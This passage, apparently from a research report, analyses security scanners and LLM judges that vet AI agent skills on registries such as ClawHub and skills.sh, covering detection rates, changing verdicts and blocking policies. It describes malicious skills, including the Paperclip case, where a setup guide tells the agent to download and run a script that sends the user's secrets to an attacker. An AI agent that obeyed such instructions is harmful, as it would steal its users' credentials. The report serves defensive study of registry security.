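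Many of these groups are too small to measure recall precisely. For example, missing all 11 file-damage samples is statistically consistent with a true recall of up to about 24%.

VirusTotal's result depends most on the mix of attacks. It caught 88% of the 703 malicious skills from real registries, which implies it caught only about 7% of the rest of MalSkillBench. Most of the real skills delivered malware, and VirusTotal caught 99% of those. It caught only three of the 18 real skills that stole files or other data, and three of the 33 that stole credentials. Guo and colleagues found many of the real skills through public reports of attacks, so antivirus companies probably had time to add them to their databases.

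*AgentTrap* (2026) reports a similar result for VirusTotal on constructed attacks. VirusTotal flagged none of 91 malicious test skills and none of 50 harmless ones. A language-model judge that the AgentTrap team built for the comparison flagged 80 of the malicious skills and two of the harmless ones.

Guo and colleagues argue that testing only on real skills is misleading because it mostly measures how well a scanner catches a few past campaigns. The objection is fair if the aim is to prepare for new attacks. But generated skills are spread roughly evenly over 108 combinations of attack and hiding place, and real attackers have no reason to spread theirs the same way. A registry that expects more of the same malware delivery would learn more from the 88% than from VirusTotal's overall 22%.

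### Whether combining scanners helps

Guo and colleagues paired older tools, matching one made for malicious software packages with one made for prompt injection. They did not combine the main skill scanners with one another. When a flag from either tool was enough, several pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged nearly every harmless one. When both tools had to agree, most pairs missed nearly all the malicious skills.

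They then added one tool of each kind to a strong skill scanner. With Sentry as the scanner, counting a skill as malicious if any of the three tools flagged it gave an F1 score of 88.5%, compared with 88.6% for Sentry alone. Requiring all three to agree reduced the false positive rate to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but recall fell to about 36%. Guo and colleagues conclude that combining tools does not help, because malice often lies in how a skill's instructions and code relate to its stated purpose, and none of the tools reliably detects malice of that kind.

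That conclusion depends partly on measuring F1 on a collection where half the skills are malicious. In a registry of 10,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious, Sentry alone would flag about 98 malicious and 2,300 harmless skills, for a precision of 4%. The unanimous rule would flag about 36 malicious and between 120 and 160 harmless skills, for a precision of around 20%. A registry that removes flagged skills without human review might prefer the unanimous rule, although about four in five of the skills it removed would be harmless. These figures are optimistic because Guo and colleagues reported the best pair of extra tools for each rule after seeing the results.

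A second check seems to help more when it looks for something different from the first. In *SkillConsist*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a tool that compares what a skill claims to do with what it does. They tested it as an addition to a static check on 84 malicious and 49 harmless skills. The static check selected 57 skills for closer testing with a language model, which caught 42 of the malicious skills and raised one false alarm. They then added the skills that their tool rated as a medium- or high-risk mismatch. Testing these 13 additional skills caught 11 more malicious ones and raised one more false alarm. The test was small and all its skills came from one collection of attacks, so the gain could be quite different in a registry.

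Chen and colleagues saw signs of a similar benefit when they compared their static scanner with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, on attacks in code. The scanner caught 83% of plainly written dangerous commands, while Claude noticed 32%. For attacks that ran a malicious program file, the scanner caught 42% and Claude noticed 84%. But they did not report how many samples at least one of the two caught. Gao and colleagues compared scanner reports and found many risks that only one scanner named, but they did not measure the actual gain in detection either, leaving that to future research.

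### Flagged skills and the projects around them

Many skills on skills.sh are part of a larger GitHub project, but scanners usually read only the skill. A command that looks dangerous in isolation may be an ordinary part of what the project does. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore went back to skills that both Cisco's scanner (at high or critical severity) and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged. There were 8,153 pairs of a flagged skill and a repository containing it. They left out skills with no surrounding project, drew 3,000 of the rest at random, and could download the repository for 2,887.

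The scoring worked as follows:

1. A language model read up to 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's README, and up to 100 lines from each of three other files.
2. It rated how well the skill matched the project's subject, code and documentation, and whether the project itself looked malicious. This produced a codebase score.
3. A metadata score measured the project's maturity from its size, age, activity and popularity.
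4. The final score gave the codebase a weight of 70% and the metadata 30%.

The average codebase score was 65 and the average metadata score was 43, for a combined average of about 58. Holzbauer and colleagues treat a score below 40 as a sign that the skill is weakly linked to its project or that the project is immature. Only 121 combinations (4.2%) scored that low.

The headline result comes from a separate count, not from the combined score. Holzbauer and colleagues counted a combination as still suspicious if the skill fitted its project, the project itself looked suspicious, and it was not a security tool. Only 15 of the 2,887 (0.52%) met all three conditions. If that is close to the true share of malicious skills, a serious flag from both scanners was wrong more than 99% of the time.

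But the check can clear a malicious skill, because an attacker could add one to a good project or build a convincing project around it. The count of 15 also leaves out skills that don't fit their project, although a poor fit could be a warning sign. Adding all 121 low-scoring combinations would raise the suspicious share to at most 4.7%. The language model also read only a small part of each project.

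The metadata score added little. Repositories with flagged skills looked much like a random set of 1,500 others, and the 15 suspicious cases had nearly the same average metadata score as the rest (41 versus 43).

Two researchers also reviewed a random sample of 20 flagged repositories. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign. This supports the view that most flags were false alarms, but 18 benign results are statistically consistent with up to about 15% of the flagged repositories being malicious. If 0.52% of repositories are suspicious, a sample of 20 would contain only 0.1 on average, so the sample was too small to test whether the scoring misses malicious ones.

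The 0.52% doesn't apply to ClawHub either. Holzbauer and colleagues had to exclude ClawHub's skills because they came without a GitHub project. The 703 real malicious skills in MalSkillBench came from ClawHub.

### One company's audit

The audit by Alfred and Bob is a single team's record, but it covers individual findings. Only seven of SkillSpector's 276 serious findings were accurate, and none showed malice. The other 269 were false alarms on material such as documentation, test files and uninstall instructions. SkillSpector also flagged the firm's own security tools for containing the patterns they block. Alfred and Bob did not read another 5,174 findings rated high, which a single rule had raised on software libraries bundled with two plugins.

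Their gate, which blocks anything with a high or critical finding, stopped nine of the ten planted malicious skills but would also have stopped 41 of the firm's 107 ordinary items. They therefore treat a block as a request for human review.

This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that SkillSpector, also run without its language model, caught none of 839 malicious skills. One reason is that they counted a skill as caught only if the tool's own verdict was to block it, which requires a risk score above 50. Under that rule, Alfred and Bob's gate would have stopped only six of the ten. Another reason is that they gave SkillSpector only the instruction text. The remaining gap probably comes from the samples, since ten skills that a team writes for a quick test are likely to be more obviously malicious than those in a research collection.

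### Why high recall and low precision can both be true

Precision falls as malicious skills become rarer, while recall stays the same. About half of the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious, but the share in public registries is far lower.

The best available counts put the share of skills that are malicious between about 0.2% and 2%. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. Further checks confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of all the skills and 3.7% of the candidates. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, which is 1.9% of the skills if each payload was in a different skill, and less if any shared one. Both counts could be too low because they would exclude malicious skills that the initial scan missed.

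This table applies Bayes' rule to the error rates from MalSkillBench to show how precision would change in a registry:

| Scanner | Precision on MalSkillBench | If 1% are malicious | If 0.16% are malicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Snyk | 93% | 12% | 2.2% |
| A.I.G | 85% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Sentry, with language model | 81% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| Cisco, with language model | 71% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Sentry's recall is 98% in every column. At a base rate of 0.16%, a registry of 10,000 skills would have 16 malicious ones. Sentry would probably catch them all, but it would also flag over 2,300 harmless skills. This calculation assumes that a scanner makes errors at the same rate in a registry as on MalSkillBench, and Wang and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt this. Even if Sentry's false positive rate were a tenth as high, its precision at that base rate would be only about 6%.

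The same reasoning explains the company audit. If 1% of skills are malicious, a collection of 107 has about a one-in-three chance of containing none, and at 0.16% the chance is 84%. Any scanner that raised an alarm on a collection with no malicious skills would have zero precision, however good its recall. The 41 items SkillSpector blocked are more informative than its precision, because they show how much work the gate would create for reviewers.

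### How far human reviewers agree

Studies that call a flag right or wrong rely on human judgement at some point, and reviewers can disagree. Meng and colleagues measured reviewer agreement on the 500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub in June 2026 and 133 skills from a collection of prompt-injection tests. Two reviewers independently decided whether what each skill declares matches what it does, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa for the two reviewers was 0.76. Since about half of the skills had a mismatch, this means they agreed on roughly 88% of the 633 skills and disagreed on about 75.

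This agreement is good, but it covers a narrower question than malice. Of the 442 mismatches the reviewers located, 218 were promised features that the skill did not provide and 183 were conflicts between the description and the actual behaviour. Only 41 were undeclared behaviours, the kind most likely to matter for security. More than half of the popular ClawHub skills (259 of 500) had at least one mismatch, so a scanner that treated every mismatch as a sign of malice would flag most of them.

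None of the other studies gives a comparable figure for malice. Guo and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on all 300 generated skills, but every one had already passed a test for malicious behaviour. The reviewers settled disagreements about the labels of real malicious skills by discussion, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Holzbauer and colleagues' reviewers agreed that all 18 repositories were benign. When reviewers give every item the same answer, the agreement expected by chance is already 100%, so kappa cannot be calculated. Because malicious skills are rare, kappa for malice could be well below 0.76 even if reviewers seldom disagreed.

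## How verdicts on skills change after the first scan

A second scan of a skill can give a different verdict from the first for four reasons. Someone may have updated the skill, or changed a page or file that it links to. The registry may have changed the scanner, or a scanner that uses a language model may have given a different answer to the same text. Only the first two can change the danger to the user. In the other two cases only the verdict changes, as when an antivirus engine changes its label for an unchanged file.

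### Updates to the skill

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attack on users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose GitHub project includes a set of skills. The attacker published a copy of the project and changed it later:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copied the whole Paperclip project under a nearly identical name |
| 5 July | skills.sh first listed the copied skills, which still matched the originals |
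| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code to the project's server software, but not to the skills |
| 11 July | The attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skills |
| 30 July | The attacker added code that started the malware during installation |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories, within 12 hours of a report from Zenity Labs |

The setup guide told the agent to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the script checked 127 locations for passwords, access keys and other secrets, then sent what it found to the attacker.

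A clean verdict on the skill files would have been correct on 5 July and wrong six days later, under the same listing name. Zenity Labs does not report what skills.sh's three scanners found on either date, so the case doesn't show whether they missed the malicious version or never scanned it.

The listing also kept the popularity it had gained while it was clean. On 11 July the leading skill was eighth on the site's trending list, and by 2 August the install counters for the whole group had passed 1.7 million. The number of victims is unknown because the counters do not track separate users. The malicious skills stayed up for 22 days. The same attacker also uploaded malware twice to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, where researchers spotted the first upload in under two hours and the second within an hour.

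An update can also come from someone other than the skill's author. The skills.sh site downloads skills from GitHub rather than storing them, so if an author renames an account, an attacker may be able to register the old name and put a different skill at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills at risk of this on skills.sh and another registry, SkillsDirectory, and reserved the old account names to protect them. Those on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads. Another 21,800 skills were no longer at the location the registries listed.

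ClawHub stores the files itself, and OpenClaw says it scans each new version. The snapshot by Koc and colleagues includes only the latest version of each skill, so it can't show how often an update changes the verdict.

### Changes to linked content

A skill can also become dangerous without any change to its own files. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes a test in which scanners cleared a security firm's skill and the firm then rewrote a web page that the skill linked to.

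The Paperclip attacker could have done the same, because the setup guide ran whatever script the server supplied that day. Some of the Paperclip skills also sent the agent to another skill for setup instructions, so a verdict on one of these could depend on a file in a different skill.

Zenity (2026) reports that over 30% of the dangerous skills it found made agents download and run files from an attacker's server. It does not say how many of those files changed after a scan, so the figure doesn't show how often remote files make an earlier verdict wrong. Zenity's scanner, AI Total, runs each skill in an isolated environment and records what the agent does. This can reveal a malicious download only if the server supplies it during the test.

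### Changes to the scanner

Replacing the language model inside a scanner can change many verdicts at once. Yang and colleagues ran several scanners with different models on 1,477 skills, of which 886 were malicious:

| Scanner | Model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 69% | 7% |
| SkillSpector | DeepSeek-V4 | 86% | 10% |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94% | 22% |
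| A.I.G | Qwen3.6 | 88% | 14% |
| A.I.G | DeepSeek-V4 | 80% | 7% |
| A.I.G | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 9% |

SkillSpector blocked 649 skills with Qwen3.6 and 966 with GPT-5.4, so at least 317 skills got a different result. Yang and colleagues ran each combination of scanner and model only once, and some verdicts would have changed on a second run with the same model. But random changes would go in both directions, so they are unlikely to explain 317 more blocks.

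The effect was larger on some collections. On MalWild, a collection of skills from public registries, A.I.G scored an F1 of 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6.

ClawHub has changed both the model and the static scanner behind its verdicts. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) shows a 4 March verdict from GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5.5 produced nearly all the registry verdicts in the May snapshot. The 24 skills shown on the dataset page that Koc and colleagues published have static results from three scanner versions (2.4.5, 2.4.22 and 2.4.24). Two skills in the same snapshot may therefore have different verdicts because ClawHub scanned them with different rules.

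### Different answers to the same text

Yang and colleagues also scanned skills five times with the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, set to zero. That setting should give the most repeatable answers, but 14% of the verdicts from Cisco's scanner still changed. In two of the tests on MalWild, 57.4% and 64.3% of verdicts changed, or about 74 and 83 of the 129 skills.

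The skills in MalWild are unusually hard to classify. All of them were originally labeled malicious, but Yang and colleagues reclassified 34 of the 129 as harmless after reading them. Verdicts on ordinary skills are probably more stable.

Scanners with fixed rules do not have this problem. Yang and colleagues rebuilt ClawHub's static scanner from its source code and rescanned six skills whose files and scanner version matched published ClawHub reports. For all six, the decisions and supporting findings matched those in the reports.

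Studies of ordinary software show that individual findings vary as well:

- *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, an image library for Python, with GPT-5 mini. The scans produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.
- *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) repeated each scan of JavaScript code five times. When a model found a flaw that Snyk's own code scanner also reports, it usually found it every time (134 of 158 cases). Of the models' other findings, about half appeared only once and 14% appeared in all five runs.
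- In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three attempts. Gemini came close, while the results of the others were comparable to a coin flip.

The Snyk result suggests that repeating a scan can help separate solid findings from weak ones. It does not prove this, because Snyk's scanner supplied the reference list and some of the other findings may be real flaws. A finding that appears every time can also be wrong, since fixed-rule scanners repeat their false alarms.

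*Agentic Security* (2026) explains why lowering the temperature is not enough to make scans repeatable. A scanner that works as an agent makes many small decisions, such as which file to open next. If each decision has at most a probability *k* of coming out the same way in a second run, the probability that two runs of *L* decisions follow the same path is at most *k* to the power *L*. With *k* at 99%, that limit is about 90% for 10 decisions but only 37% for 100. Cutting the number of decisions left to the model therefore helps more than making each one slightly more predictable. Runs that take different paths can still reach the same verdict.

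A single finding that appears in one scan but not the next can change the label. In SkillSpector, for example, a score of 45 results in a recommendation of caution, but one more medium finding raises the score to 55 and changes the recommendation to "do not install". If a language-model scanner's verdict changes when the skill's files have not, the user should look for the finding that appeared or disappeared before assuming that the skill has become more or less dangerous.

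### Why VirusTotal's flag rate on ClawHub fell

In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged 4,421 of 12,213 ClawHub skills, or 36.2%. By 31 May the rate was 7.75%. Xiong and Zhang's counts from 22 June work out at 7.8%, so the rate fell in the spring and then held steady.

The number of flags rose to 5,225, while the number of skills with a VirusTotal result grew more than fivefold, to 65,640. No study has followed the same skills from March to May, but the published data allow a partial test of several explanations.

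Missing results account for almost none of the difference between the March and May figures. The March figure leaves out skills without a result, while the May figure counts them as not flagged. Leaving them out of the May figure too would make it 8.0%.

**Growth and removals** both occurred, but they don't explain the change in VirusTotal's results on their own. OpenClaw automatically bans malware publishers, and two of the three most downloaded skills also disappeared from ClawHub's download service after a "suspicious" flag, according to the blog Rotifer. But at least 53,427 of the skills with results in May were not in the March sample. Even if all 5,225 flags had been on those skills, VirusTotal would have flagged at most 9.8% of them. So either the added skills were very different from the earlier ones, or VirusTotal's results were produced differently.

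**The added skills did differ.** Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills, while only about 10% of those in the May snapshot included code. If VirusTotal flagged only skills with code, and at a constant rate, this change alone would have reduced the share of all skills it flagged to about 8.3%. But VirusTotal flagged three of the 24 skills on the dataset page, and none of the three has bundled files in the released data. The 10% may also be too low, because the judge model's summary of one of the three, a robot controller, mentions a helper script that is missing from the release.

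**ClawHub's rules changed**, although this probably did not affect the count directly. By mid-May, according to ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, verdicts from Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model tool, were only advisory. They no longer decided whether ClawHub approved a skill and could not hide one by themselves. ClawHub had also narrowed its "suspicious" filter to high-impact concerns from its own language-model review, malicious findings, and antivirus detections backed by other evidence. These rules govern ClawHub's own labels, and VirusTotal still listed the three flagged skills as "suspicious", although no antivirus engine had detected a problem in them.

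**Less use of Code Insight** fits the numbers best. Only nine of the 24 skills have the kind of verdict that Code Insight gives, and three of those are "suspicious", close to the March rate of 36.2%. The other 15 are all "clean". If Code Insight still flagged skills at that rate and the engines flagged almost none, about 14,400 Code Insight verdicts would account for all the flags in May. ClawHub was roughly that size in March, when Holzbauer and colleagues collected 16,755 skills.

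Judging by the timestamps, the nine may be older skills. ClawHub's static scanner checked all nine before 05:03 on 30 April, and the other skills with a recorded time were all checked after 05:07. If the scanner worked through the catalogue from oldest to newest, the older skills had kept their Code Insight verdicts while newer ones had only engine results.

This is only a possible cause, because 24 skills is a very small sample. ClawHub's *VirusTotal security* also shows a result from 1 May for the skill *clawsec-feed*, so Code Insight had not stopped completely. Anyone with the full dataset could check by comparing the flag rates of skills with and without a Code Insight verdict. Until someone does, the fall from 36.2% to 7.75% is not good evidence that ClawHub became safer.

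### Rescans and missing results

The daily rescans that OpenClaw announced in February reused any existing Code Insight result for the same files. They would therefore detect a changed file but would not analyze an unchanged skill again.

The static results were often older. For 20 of the 24 skills on the dataset page, they dated from 30 April, a month before the snapshot. The only scans OpenClaw describes in its account from around 1 June are those run when a publisher submits a new version. OpenClaw also lets owners request a rescan if they think ClawHub has wrongly flagged or held their skill.

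Cost is one reason not to repeat language-model scans daily. Yang and colleagues estimate that A.I.G costs about $0.55 per skill with GPT-5.4 and less than half a cent with Qwen3.6. Scanning all 67,453 skills in the May snapshot once would cost about $37,000 with GPT-5.4 or about $300 with Qwen3.6. A registry could save most of that money by rescanning a skill only when its files or the scanner change, but it would then miss changes to linked content.

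Some results that look reassuring mean only that nobody has an answer yet. OpenClaw and Koc and colleagues use these terms:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | The audit has not finished |
| Error | The audit could not finish |
| Stale | A result exists but is presumably out of date |
| No VirusTotal findings | ClawHub has no engine counts to summarise |
| 62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean | The engines returned results, and none flagged the skill |

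Only the last of these is evidence that a scan found nothing. In the May snapshot, 233 skills had a stale VirusTotal result and 1,580 had none. Even a clean registry verdict can be issued without a check of the skill's files. The judge model gave the skill *clawddocs-zc* a "clean" verdict with low confidence. According to its explanation, it had received no malicious signal, but the skill's files were not available to check.

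### What a verdict must record

A later reader can interpret a verdict only if the registry keeps these details with it:

| Detail | What it lets the reader check |
|---|---|
| Hash of every file in the skill | Whether the verdict applies to the files on offer now |
| Version of the skill | Which release the scanner examined |
| Version of the scanner, its rules and any language model | Whether a new verdict could come from a new tool |
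| Date of the scan | How much could have changed since |
| Linked content examined, with its own hashes | Whether the verdict covers what the agent will download |

The hash has to cover the whole package. In the Paperclip attack, the malicious command was in a secondary file that the agent opened only for setup, and that file could have changed without changing the hash of SKILL.md. Zenity Labs also recorded two different hashes for the malicious *paperclip* skill, one from 20 July and one from 30 July, and the skill's name alone would not have been enough to tell the two apart.

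ClawHub's VirusTotal record for *clawsec-feed* gives the hash, the skill's version, the date and the source of the verdict, and its ClawScan records name the judge model. A complete VirusTotal entry on the dataset page gives the date and the number of engines that returned each result, but doesn't name the engines. That omission matters because the number of engines varied from 55 to 67 across the 24 skills. Koc and colleagues recommend that future releases of the dataset include the scanner's version, the time of each scan, the exact revision of the skill and, where relevant, the model and policy versions.

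## How registries turn several verdicts into one decision

Once a registry has the scanners' results for a skill, it has to decide whether to offer the skill, warn about it or block it. There are at least six ways to do this, and some registries mix them:

| Policy | Who uses or proposes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show every report | skills.sh | Users have to resolve the conflicts themselves |
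| Let a language model judge | ClawHub | The judge can share errors with the scanners |
| Block on any serious flag | Alfred and Bob, for their own firm | False alarms add up |
| Take a vote | Many antivirus studies | It counts scanners that look for different things as equals |
| Fit a statistical model | Koc and colleagues | The model may estimate something other than malice |
| Send disputed skills to people | Koc and colleagues | There are too many |

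### Showing every report

Users of skills.sh have to weigh the scanners' reports themselves, which can be hard. On 4 May 2026, for example, Snyk rated *claudeclaw*, a skill that connects Claude to the messaging service Telegram, as high risk, while Gen Agent Trust Hub rated it safe. Both reports list the skill's installation of a Telegram plugin and the risk that incoming messages could carry hostile instructions. Agent Trust Hub's report also includes the skill's instruction to accept messages only from known accounts, which may explain the milder rating. Snyk's only high-severity finding was about how the skill handles credentials.

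Gao and colleagues suggest separating shared findings from those that only one scanner reports. For *claudeclaw*, the plugin and the messages would appear once, as shared findings. They also warn that scanners may agree on a low rating because they all miss the same problem.

JFrog, which sells software for running private registries, leaves the final decision to each customer. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* defines a malicious result as high-confidence proof, and a suspicious result as behaviour that could be harmless or malicious, depending on context the scanner lacks. The customer, who may have that context, sets a policy for each kind of result.

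### One scan and an override

Anthropic avoids conflicts between scanners by using only one. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a check that Claude runs when somebody uploads or edits a third-party skill in an organisation's account. There are three results:

- **Pass:** the skill installs normally.
- **Warn:** Claude could not fully verify the skill, and users must acknowledge a caution before using it.
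- **Fail:** Claude found malicious content, and the skill is blocked.

An owner, or a member with the right permission, can select "Allow anyway" for a skill with a warning or a block. This removes the notice for everyone with access, but only for that version. Anthropic is still introducing the option, so some organisations don't have it yet.

Uploading an unchanged skill again returns the stored result. This stops people from resubmitting a skill until it passes, but it also preserves a wrong first result.

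The scan does not cover skills that were in the organisation before scanning began, skills that people create with Claude, or organisations with certain data-handling arrangements. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* says the scan also excludes skills uploaded through the API, and recommends a manual review checklist even where scanning is on. Anthropic also warns that the scan looks only for skills built to misuse their access, so a carelessly written skill could pass and still do damage.

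Only Enterprise customers get Anthropic's malware scan of add-ons. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), teams of two can use the add-on marketplace, but an Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats. Microsoft scans every extension in its VS Code marketplace for all users.

### What ClawHub's judge sees

ClawHub's judge model can overrule every scanner in either direction. In the July version of OpenClaw's ClawScan, the judge works in a temporary folder that holds a copy of the skill, the scanners' output and the metadata, so it can inspect the files itself.

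By late November, the judge received the skill's instructions and files, its declared permissions, the findings from SkillSpector and A.I.G, and context from the publisher. OpenClaw describes the main question as coherence, meaning whether the skill's description and requested access match its contents. Neither a powerful command nor an A.I.G finding is enough to block a skill.

This approach uses information that a vote would discard. A backup tool and a password stealer may both read private files, but the judge can also consider their stated purposes. However, some of that information comes from the publisher, who has an interest in the result. A note explaining why a skill needs network access helps honest authors avoid false alarms, but dishonest authors can write one too.

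OpenClaw says its research found that scanners with a judge work better than any single scanner, but the research did not test this. Koc and colleagues explain that they measured agreement, not correctness, and they had no released set of human-checked answers to compare the judge against.

OpenClaw tests proposed changes to ClawHub's configuration on part of SkillTrustBench. Tencent's Zhuque Lab helped build that benchmark and also makes A.I.G, one of the judge's current inputs, so a good score on it could overstate how well the judge handles skills from other sources.

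### Why the judge agrees with SkillSpector

In the May snapshot, the judge gave a "suspicious" rating to 58% of the skills that SkillSpector flagged and 18% of the rest. Some of this agreement presumably reflects real risks, but there are two other possible causes.

One reason SkillSpector and the judge may agree is that both use language models, which may flag the same wording or miss the same trick. ClawScan also allows SkillSpector to run on an OpenAI model, so the scanner and the judge could use the same model. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect this shared mechanism rather than independent confirmation.

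The other cause is influence. The judge receives SkillSpector's findings before it reaches a verdict, so its verdict is not fully independent, even if it can disagree with them.

The judge sometimes disagrees with the scanners. It gave a clean verdict to 41% of the skills that SkillSpector flagged, and it rated as suspicious 5,333 skills that no scanner had flagged. These figures don't show whether the judge was right in those cases.

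An experiment could separate the two causes. OpenClaw could run the judge on the same skills with and without SkillSpector's findings and count how many verdicts change. It could then repeat the test with a judge from another company. Each version would need several runs, since a language model can give different verdicts on identical text. People would still have to check a sample to learn which verdicts were correct.

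### Malicious verdicts with no scanner flag

The judge gave 206 skills a malicious verdict, and none of the three scanners flagged 50 of them (24.3%). The judge may have caught malicious skills that the scanners missed, or it may have mislabeled harmless ones, in which case up to about a quarter of its malicious verdicts are wrong. The published data aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

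Koc and colleagues attribute these verdicts to the skill's origin, its metadata and the registry's moderation history. That could be a strength, because when a known malware publisher returns with a new skill, the account's history may be better evidence than a file no engine has scanned before. But for some of the 50, the scanners may just have returned no result.

Outsiders cannot reproduce these decisions because the dataset includes the scanners' results and a short summary from the judge, but not the moderation history. People have confirmed that some skills in the collection are malicious, but Koc and colleagues chose not to release those labels yet. Comparing those labels with the 50 verdicts would be a good start.

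A publisher who thinks a verdict is wrong can download the stored scan results for a blocked version, correct the skill and upload a new one, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. ClawHub's moderator instructions, as published by Tessl, also let staff restore a skill with a manual "clean" label while keeping the scanners' original records. Without those records, the label would make it look as if the scanners had never flagged the skill.

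### Granola, roku and browse

Three skills from the snapshot show what a judge can do that a simpler rule can't, and where its labels can mislead.

SkillSpector gave both *granola* and *roku* its maximum risk score of 100. The judge rated *granola*, the meeting-notes skill, as clean because it discloses that it uses the user's login. It rated *roku*, the television controller, as suspicious because of its poorly disclosed command channels. The author's good standing with OpenClaw did not change the *roku* verdict.

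No cut-off on SkillSpector's score could produce both verdicts. Blocking every skill with a serious flag would remove both skills. A majority vote would pass *roku*, because VirusTotal and the static scanner found nothing wrong with it.

Disclosure is a sensible way to separate the two, but an honest description does not make a login token less valuable to a thief. A clean verdict on *granola* therefore means that the skill matches its description, and users still have to decide whether they want what it describes.

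The third skill, *browse*, got a malicious verdict for promoting stealth browsers and residential proxies, which make automated traffic look like it comes from ordinary home users. Koc and colleagues defend refusing such tools, and a registry can reasonably do so. But the "malicious" label is misleading, because users who see it will probably think the skill attacks them. A separate label such as "prohibited" would avoid this and keep abuse tools out of the malware count.

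### Blocking, voting and statistical models

If a registry blocks a skill whenever any scanner flags it, adding scanners can add false alarms but never remove them. *Beyond F1* (2026) tested this on files that contain AI models, which can also hide malicious code. One scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all 70 malicious families and 60 of the 65 harmless ones, and adding two more scanners changed neither number.

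The policy works better when it is limited to a few specific warning signs. In May, ClawHub acted at once when its static scanner returned "malicious", but waited for the judge when a pattern was only suspicious. Few skills matched the malicious patterns. In the snapshot, 29 matched the one for cryptocurrency mining and ten matched the one for stealth browsers. But a mistaken match put a hold on the publisher, which hid all of that publisher's skills until an administrator lifted it.

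A majority vote would have missed at least 172 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict.

Koc and colleagues propose a statistical model that combines the scanners' results into one estimate. Dawid and Skene's model, fitted to the counts Koc and colleagues published, puts about 38% of skills in the "bad" class. It gives SkillSpector 80% recall and a 29% false positive rate, and VirusTotal 13% recall and a 4% false positive rate.

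That class is too large to consist of malicious skills, which make up perhaps 0.2% to 2% of a registry. Its size is close to the 38% of skills that the judge rated suspicious or malicious, although the match is partly luck, since sampling error alone could move the estimate by several points. The model seems to have found skills that deserve a closer look. A registry that used it to remove malware would also remove many skills that are not malicious, and the model's output would not show the mistake.

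The model would also be harder to fit now. ClawHub's November audit page shows results from only two scanners, and the method needs three.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Any policy that blocks skills makes a trade between two errors, and the right balance depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a skill is malicious, C_fp the cost of blocking a harmless skill, and C_fn the cost of passing a malicious one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and passing has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when

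p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

A hobbyist might lose $20 worth of time by doing without a harmless skill and $1,000 by installing a malicious one, so the threshold is 20 ÷ 1,020, or about 2%. A bank might lose $500 and $10 million in the same two cases, so its threshold is 500 ÷ 10,000,500, or about 0.005%. These amounts are invented, but a large gap between the two users is realistic.

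The May snapshot gives rough probabilities to compare with these thresholds, if the judge's malicious verdicts are treated as correct:

| Scan result | Share with a malicious verdict | Hobbyist | Bank |
|---|---:|---|---|
| VirusTotal flag | 2.9% | Block | Block |
| SkillSpector flag | 0.04% | Install | Block |
| No flag from any scanner | 0.16% | Install | Block |

The bank would block every skill, whatever the scanners report, because even a skill with no flags is more than 30 times as likely to be malicious as the bank's threshold allows. The hobbyist could ignore SkillSpector if malice is the only concern.

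The costs also depend on what the agent can access. If the hobbyist runs the agent on a separate machine with no passwords on it, a malicious skill might cost only $50. The threshold would then rise to 29%, and the rule would allow even a skill that VirusTotal flagged.

A third option is to have a person read the skill first. If the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when it costs less than both blocking and passing. For the bank, passing a skill with no flags has an expected cost of about $15,700 and blocking it about $500, so any review under $500 is worth paying for. For the hobbyist, passing the same skill has an expected cost of $1.57, which is less than the cost of even a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

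A registry has to choose one label for both users, and any threshold will be wrong for at least one of them. This is a good reason to publish the evidence behind the label and let organisations set their own rules, as JFrog does. Organisations also have to consider more than malice. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) found 705 skills that ClawHub's judge and all three scanners had cleared but that instruct agents to take an action many organisations forbid.

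### How much work human review would take

Koc and colleagues suggest having people review a sample of the disputed skills. The reviewers would record separate answers about each skill's purpose, behaviour, access and disclosure instead of a single label, and how often they disagreed would be reported. Reviewing a sample could measure the judge's errors, but reviewing every doubtful skill would take much more work.

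If each review takes 15 minutes, one person would need 6,376 hours to review the 25,504 suspicious skills, or about four years at 1,600 hours a year. At five minutes each it would take a little over a year, and at an hour each about 16 years. Using two reviewers per skill would double the total hours of work.

The choice of queue matters as much as the speed:

| Skills sent to review | Number | Hours at 15 minutes each |
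|---|---:|---:|
| Any disagreement among the three scanners | 35,132 | 8,783 |
| All suspicious verdicts | 25,504 | 6,376 |
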